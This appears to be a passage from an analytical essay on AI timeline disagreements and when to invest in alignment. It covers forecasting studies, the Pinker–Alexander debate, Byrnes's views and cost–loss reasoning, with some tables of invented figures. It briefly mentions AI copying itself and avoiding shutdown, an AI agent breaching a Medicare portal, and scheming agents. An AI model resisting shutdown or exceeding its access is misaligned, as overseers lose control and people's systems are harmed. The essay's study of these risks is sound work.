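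For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

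Both groups hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measured each crux by how far people expected it to move them. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. Such a crux is only 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe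 happens. For at least half the people in each group, the best crux was at least this informative.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, though people argue about them constantly.

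The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. People can therefore agree that something close to AGI is likely by 2100 and still disagree widely about what follows.

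Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that people share the same priors. Participants also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030, so deference may be part of why members of each camp agree with one another.

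Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI. Many of the concerned participants came through the network of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents seem somewhat more likely to shift each other's beliefs. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists can often run an experiment together, while the AI participants mostly have to wait until 2030 for evidence. A forecaster who wants the two camps to agree before settling on a date will probably have to wait as well.

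### From an impression to a final forecast

Suppose that Eva, an imaginary forecaster, wants a distribution at the end of 2026 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. She could proceed like this:

1. She writes down her own impression before looking at anyone else's numbers.
2. She lists the serious rival views, with one entry for each school of thought, however many people belong to it. Where she can, she uses people's impressions instead of their final views, and she adjusts forecasts of other milestones to match hers.
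3. She asks whom she would expect to be right if they disagreed, judging by track record, knowledge and incentives, and ignoring whether she likes the conclusion. The answers become weights.
4. She averages the probabilities for each date using those weights.
5. She raises her own weight only if she has evidence or an argument that the others haven't considered, and she shows it to someone who disagrees before relying on it.
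6. She changes the weights to see which of them matter.

The figures below are invented, though the rival views loosely follow the main positions in the debate.

| View | Weight | By end of 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva's impression | 20% | 10% | 25% | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| AI research soon accelerates itself | 30% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Progress continues on a slower path | 30% | 10% | 18% | 35% | 62% | 80% |
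| Current methods lack something essential | 20% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 35% | 55% |
| Eva's final view | – | 19% | 31% | 48% | 68% | 80% |

Deferring to other people moves Eva's median only from early 2035 to early 2037, but it makes her give more weight to both early and late dates. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2028 almost doubles, and her chance that it hasn't arrived by 2060 rises from 15% to 20%.

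The weight she gives her own impression hardly matters, because it was already near the middle. If she doubles that weight to 40% and shrinks the others in proportion, her forecast for 2030 falls from 31% to 29%. Moving ten points of weight from the slower-path view to the self-accelerating research view would instead raise it to 35%, so she should spend her time on the dispute between those two views. Self-trust matters far more to someone whose view is at one end of the range. If a believer in self-accelerating research used the same table and raised the weight on that view from 30% to 60%, the forecast for 2030 would rise from 31% to 45%.

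Eva should publish her impression, her final view and the weights she used, so that the next person can use her impression without double-counting other people's views. She should also write down now which results would change the weights. Otherwise, in 2028 she may be tempted to conclude that her favourite school had expected whatever happened.

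## Whether doubt about capabilities makes alignment less urgent

Many people who doubt that AGI is near conclude that alignment research can wait. Others with the same doubt want the research to start now, because preparing may take a long time and even a modest chance of early AGI could be dangerous.

### The case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might become overpopulated one day, but nobody had landed there yet, so nobody could do much about it. He also thought talk of killer robots distracted people from a nearer problem, machines taking jobs.

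Yann LeCun made a similar point in 2024, writing that somebody needs at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone rushes to control AI much smarter than people. Engineers can't make a particular machine safe without knowing roughly how it works.

The history of alignment research gives this argument some support. Much of the early work studied idealised agents that pursue a fixed goal perfectly, and people now working to make language models safe use little of it. But in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They intended this partly as safety research, and five years later OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. So early work can be useful, though it is hard to tell in advance which projects will be.

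Waiting also risks finishing the work too late, and that risk depends on the timeline. Suppose a researcher can do a piece of work now or wait until 2029, when people will know more. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives first, the later work has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as valuable to make up for the risk. With Ege Erdil's estimate of 10–20%, it would have to be 11–25% more valuable, and with Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50%, it would have to be more than twice as valuable. Someone who shares Erdil's estimate could reasonably wait, unless other people need the early results to build on.

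Money and attention are also limited. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that humanity has limited brainpower and capacity for anxiety, so it can't worry about everything. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replies that this begs the question, because whether AI deserves some of the money depends on how serious the risk is. A small risk could still justify modest spending. The reply is right about the first researchers and the first few million dollars, but it doesn't show how much more to spend.

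### The case for starting now

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, asks people to imagine that a superior alien civilisation emails us to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Nobody would reply that it was too early to think about this. In response to Ng, Russell says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

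The alien comparison shows that a distant date does not by itself justify doing nothing. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that AGI is coming at all, because the email leaves no doubt that the aliens are coming. People can also study each version of AI before building the next, whereas they could learn nothing about the aliens until they landed.

Learning along the way only helps if people react to what they learn. In his 2017 essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He describes a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes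 leaving socially acceptable. He expected no such alarm for AGI, so he thought people waiting for one would act too late.

His prediction has held up fairly well. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, observe that AI had already passed professional exams and quickly gained huge numbers of users, yet no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. But reacting is now much more acceptable. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes AI companies themselves suggesting a coordinated slowdown. If this counts as the alarm, it came when some forecasters expect superintelligence within a year or two, which would leave little time for anything slow.

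When to start work on alignment depends on how long it will take as well as on when AGI arrives. If making AGI safe takes 15 years, even someone who expects AGI in 2040 should already have begun. If it takes three years, they could wait until 2037. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and doubts about AI's capabilities don't help us find out.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the main disputes about AI will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise, and he wants to pause development now. His point about unresolved disputes is a good reason not to wait for agreement. It doesn't by itself support a pause over less drastic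 measures, because that choice also depends on the downsides of each.

### Pinker's exchange with Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which sets out his arguments. He accepts that AI is dangerous in some ways but calls most scenarios in which it destroys humanity preposterous.

Pinker's first argument is about capabilities. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

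Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later versions will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will exceed people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability. He also points out that different mental abilities tend to go together in rats, primates and people, and also in AI models, where those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

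He then reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, when language models made mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making them. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Models soon learned to solve the trophy problem, and OpenAI's later models solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Alexander is clearly right about the record, and anyone who has repeatedly doubted the next improvement should put less weight on such doubts. But he doesn't fully answer the point about experiments, which is that a very intelligent machine might still have to wait months to see whether a drug works or a factory runs. That could limit how much power it gains, however soon it arrives.

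Pinker also distrusts numerical estimates of the risk. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". In an earlier passage, published on the blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that believers start with a couple of assumptions and then keep adding dubious ones.

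The more assumptions a prediction depends on, the less likely it is to be true. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Both results are high enough to justify some precautions, and there may be several separate routes to disaster, which would raise the total.

Alexander and Pinker disagree about AI but want similar policies. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes how a sceptic can reach that position. He is sympathetic to doubts about imminent superintelligence, but he thinks the arguments for them show at most that AI will change the world more slowly and less completely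 than believers expect. Since none of these arguments is conclusive, he thinks sceptics have to allow for being wrong when society decides what to do.

### Aiming research at a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he is more worried about AI than almost anyone. In the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he estimates the chance of doom at 90%.

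In *My AGI safety research* (2026), Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which differs from language models and is more powerful. He expects someone to work out or reinvent this algorithm eventually, so he studies how the brain learns and what makes people care about one another, hoping to build something similar into brain-like AI.

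In *Foom & Doom 1*, he still takes seriously an old scenario in which a small team, using very little computing power, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue would give little notice of such a system. A person who rejects language models as a path to AGI may therefore have less reason to rely on warning signs than someone who expects steady progress.

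Doubt about capabilities also changes how much reassurance to take from today's AI. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. It matters little to Byrnes. His interviewer had been surprised by how friendly the latest Claude Code was, but in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* Byrnes explains why he still expects a ruthless superintelligence. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes the related argument that if language models don't scheme, this is evidence that they can't become AGI, not that AGI will be safe.

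This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because good behaviour by current models can never count against it. Byrnes's research is still worthwhile if there is a reasonable chance that he is right about language models and few other people are working on the problem.

Byrnes also answers LeCun's house cat comparison. LeCun published a design for an intelligent machine in 2022, and in 2023 Byrnes argued that the design left alignment unsolved because nobody knew how to choose built-in drives that would make the machine behave well. Researchers can look for dangers in a proposed design before anyone has made it work.

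### Timing and danger are separate questions

Not everyone who expects AGI soon fears it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March 2024 that AI might within five years pass any test people take, yet he often criticises warnings of catastrophe. He has a financial interest in both opinions because Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on.

Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will produce AGI and wants strict regulation. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He then told the US Senate that an agency should review AI systems before companies release them widely, much as regulators review drugs. He worries about unreliable AI and its misuse, neither of which requires general intelligence. His doubts about the technology are part of his reason for wanting regulation.

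AI researchers as a group also have fairly long timelines and are still concerned about AI risk. Alexander reports on AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which 1,580 researchers answered. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

We can therefore infer little from a person's timeline about how dangerous they think AGI would be or whether they think alignment research can help. Anyone deciding what to do needs an opinion on all three.

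### How likely is likely enough

People sometimes argue against preparing because AI progress may stall, as it has before. Byrnes agrees that further progress isn't guaranteed but calls a guarantee "the wrong threshold" for preparing. He compares the argument to Pascal's wager in reverse, where people refuse to prepare for a danger because there is some chance it won't happen.

A simple rule gives a better threshold. Suppose preparing costs *C* whatever happens. If AGI arrives by a certain date, preparing averts an expected loss of *L*, and otherwise it averts nothing. If the chance of AGI by then is *p*, the expected benefit is *pL*. Preparing is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

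*p* > *C*/*L*.

*L* is the loss that the preparation averts, not the loss from the whole catastrophe. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. It thinks early AGI would bring a 5% chance of one, and that a $10 billion research programme would cut that chance by a tenth, to 4.5%. Then *L* is half a percent of $100 trillion, or $500 billion, and *C*/*L* is 2%. If the programme would cut the risk by only a thousandth, *L* falls to $5 billion, which is less than the programme costs, so it isn't worthwhile even if AGI is certain to arrive early.

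Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The rule partly guards against this by requiring people to estimate how much the spending would reduce that chance, which is usually the hardest number to find.

The example below applies the rule to the odds Erdil and Kokotajlo give for an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029, using invented costs.

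| Measure | Cost per $100 of expected loss averted | Erdil, 10–20% | Kokotajlo, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alignment research and testing | $2 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Emergency plans and legal powers to halt a dangerous project | $15 | Depends where in his range | Worthwhile |
| A one-year pause in frontier development | $35 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| An indefinite ban | $80 | Not worthwhile | Only if his odds are above 80% |

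The gap between the two forecasters matters for measures that cost between about $20 and $50 per $100 of loss averted, such as the pause in this example. It doesn't affect cheap research, which is easily justified on either forecaster's odds. Whether the odds are 12% or 14% doesn't matter much, so Pinker's complaint about false precision is no reason to ignore the rule. Someone who can only say "probably between 5% and 30%" can still approve the research.

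The two men's real positions roughly fit this pattern. Both want a serious plan, but Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a few years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But Erdil's reason may not be his timeline. Patel subtitled their November conversation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", which is an argument that an early pause would achieve too little.

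Disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be can matter more than disagreement about when it will arrive. Suppose Kokotajlo thinks a pause would avert five times as much harm as Erdil thinks it would, because he considers misalignment much more likely. On his estimate of the harm, the pause would cost $7 per $100 of loss averted instead of $35. Anyone who accepted that estimate would favour the pause even with Erdil's odds of 10–20%. The difference would be larger still for someone who agreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *The Problem*, which calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development.

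The rule assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, but many measures can start small. A government that isn't ready to order a pause could work out now how it would verify one. This planning costs far less than a pause and makes a later one more effective.

### A one-year project or a five-year one

Individual researchers face a similar choice about how long their projects should take. Suppose a project is valuable only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The early distribution below loosely follows Kokotajlo's latest odds, and the late one uses Toby Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The other figures are invented.

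| AGI by the end of | Early distribution | Late distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 4% |
| 2028 | 50% | 8% |
| 2029 | 60% | 12% |
| 2030 | 66% | 16% |
| 2031 | 70% | 20% |

A one-year project that starts now has a 75% chance of finishing in time under the early distribution and a 96% chance under the late one. For a five-year project, the chances are 30% and 80%. The five-year project also takes five times as much work, so it should be compared with five one-year projects done in a row. If each one-year project is worth 1 unit, their total expected value is the sum of their chances of finishing in time. Suppose the five-year project is worth 6 units, slightly more than the five one-year projects combined.

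| | Early distribution | Late distribution | Half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-year projects | 2.29 | 4.40 | 3.35 |
| One five-year project worth 6 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 3.30 |
| Value at which the long project breaks even | 7.6 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The short projects are better under the early distribution, and the long one is better under the late distribution. Someone who gives the two distributions equal weight should be almost indifferent between the short projects and the long one, and could sensibly choose the project they would do best.

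The break-even values are closer than one might expect. The five-year project is less than half as likely to finish in time under the early distribution, but the later short projects also have a high risk of missing the date. A project worth ten short ones would be the better choice under either distribution.

Some long projects are probably worth that much. In his essay for Forethought, Ord describes co-founding Giving What We Can in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined, pledging part of their income to effective charities. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose successes, and many new organisations and fields fail, so the average long project will do worse.

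Ord once thought that AGI might be too close for him to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, but even with a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, it keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

### Spreading work across dates

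A whole field doesn't have to choose one date. Extra effort on a single scenario usually achieves less and less, because the first researchers take the most promising problems. Suppose each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit. The best share of effort for each scenario is then proportional to its probability multiplied by how much is at stake. Kokotajlo's spring forecast, which Ord divided by American presidential term, gives these shares:

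| AGI arrives in | Share if all periods count equally | Share if the current term counts double |
|---|---|---|
| The current term | 28% | 44% |
| The next term | 35% | 27% |
| The term after that | 13% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | 19% |

Even with double weight on the current term, more than half the effort goes to later terms. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, which would justify putting more of the effort into early work, but still not all of it.

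The same reasoning applies to choosing which kind of AI to prepare for. If there is a 20% chance that AGI will come from something unlike today's language models, and only 5% of alignment researchers are preparing for that, one more researcher would add almost five times as much by joining them as by working on language models. Even someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong therefore has a good reason to fund people like him.

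One reason to give early scenarios extra weight is that society would be least prepared for them. Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so each person's direct work matters more. He thinks this can outweigh the risk that a project finishes too late. Today's researchers also know which companies, governments and AI systems they would be dealing with in 2028. By 2035, other companies might be leading, China might have a much stronger chip industry, and the public might demand much tougher laws.

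Later scenarios have their own advantages, since the benefits of starting a field or training students now would build up for years. But work for a distant date should rely less on today's politics, and campaigners should be less willing to compromise to please whoever is in power.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early AGI. He suspects that AI safety specialists may already focus on it too much, since he hears many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of who is working on what, and without one a person can't tell which scenario needs more work.

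### What false alarms cost

Preparing for AGI that doesn't arrive can do harm as well as waste money. Sarma and colleagues list harms from premature regulation that are hard to measure. Start-ups may be unable to afford compliance that large companies can, open-source developers may give up, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread across many people and years, whereas a catastrophe is easy to picture.

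Pinker worries that warnings about existential threats hurt morale. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes him on a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on themselves and those they love. The critique replies that writers on these dangers often stress how good the future could be if humanity avoids them. The survey also can't show that warnings make people give up, since people who are already pessimistic may be more likely to believe them.

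Focusing on distant dangers might also weaken protection against present ones. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" had made ordinary security worse. The warning about priorities is fair, but work on the two kinds of danger overlaps. Limiting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does would help against both a careless agent and a scheming one.

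The cost that matters most to forecasters may be credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI once 2027 passes without incident, because so many journalists reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The cost–loss rule can include this. If a false alarm costs *K* in lost credibility, preparing is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*, or

*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*).

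Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 10. If a false alarm causes no loss of credibility, the threshold is 10%, which Erdil's odds just meet. If that loss is 20, the threshold rises to 25%, which is above his range but well below Kokotajlo's odds.

Quiet preparation has a *K* close to zero, because nobody is embarrassed if a laboratory studies alignment for ten years before AGI arrives. *K* is much higher for a public campaign that names a year. Doubt about timelines should therefore make people more careful about what they predict in public than about what they research. Campaigners can lower *K* by giving a range of dates and the chance that each one passes uneventfully.

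### Fixing triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects or doing more than half of AI research. Doing so makes it harder to explain away each new result, as Yudkowsky feared people would.

They also warn against letting such triggers set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to define, experts argue about whether AI has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A sensible compromise is for a trigger to require a review by a fixed deadline, with several responses already prepared. A trigger without a deadline or a named person responsible would be easy to ignore.

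Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should depend on what an AI model has been shown to be capable of, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is already a concern. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. But governments need years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes, so they have to build the system for delivering that help before they know whether they will need it. Support for research and training should continue whatever the timeline, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

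Some of these reviews may come soon. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August. If that share keeps rising at close to its recent pace, it could pass 50% during 2027. A government that adopted this trigger would need access to companies' internal data, because outsiders can't measure the share. An annual review might miss most of the change.

Both of RAND's suggested triggers are reasons to worry more. A government should also choose results that would make it worry less about early scenarios, such as AI companies still depending on human researchers at the end of 2028, or several large increases in computing power bringing little improvement. Either result would be a reason to move money from emergency measures to longer projects, while keeping the basic alignment research that was worthwhile even at Erdil's odds.
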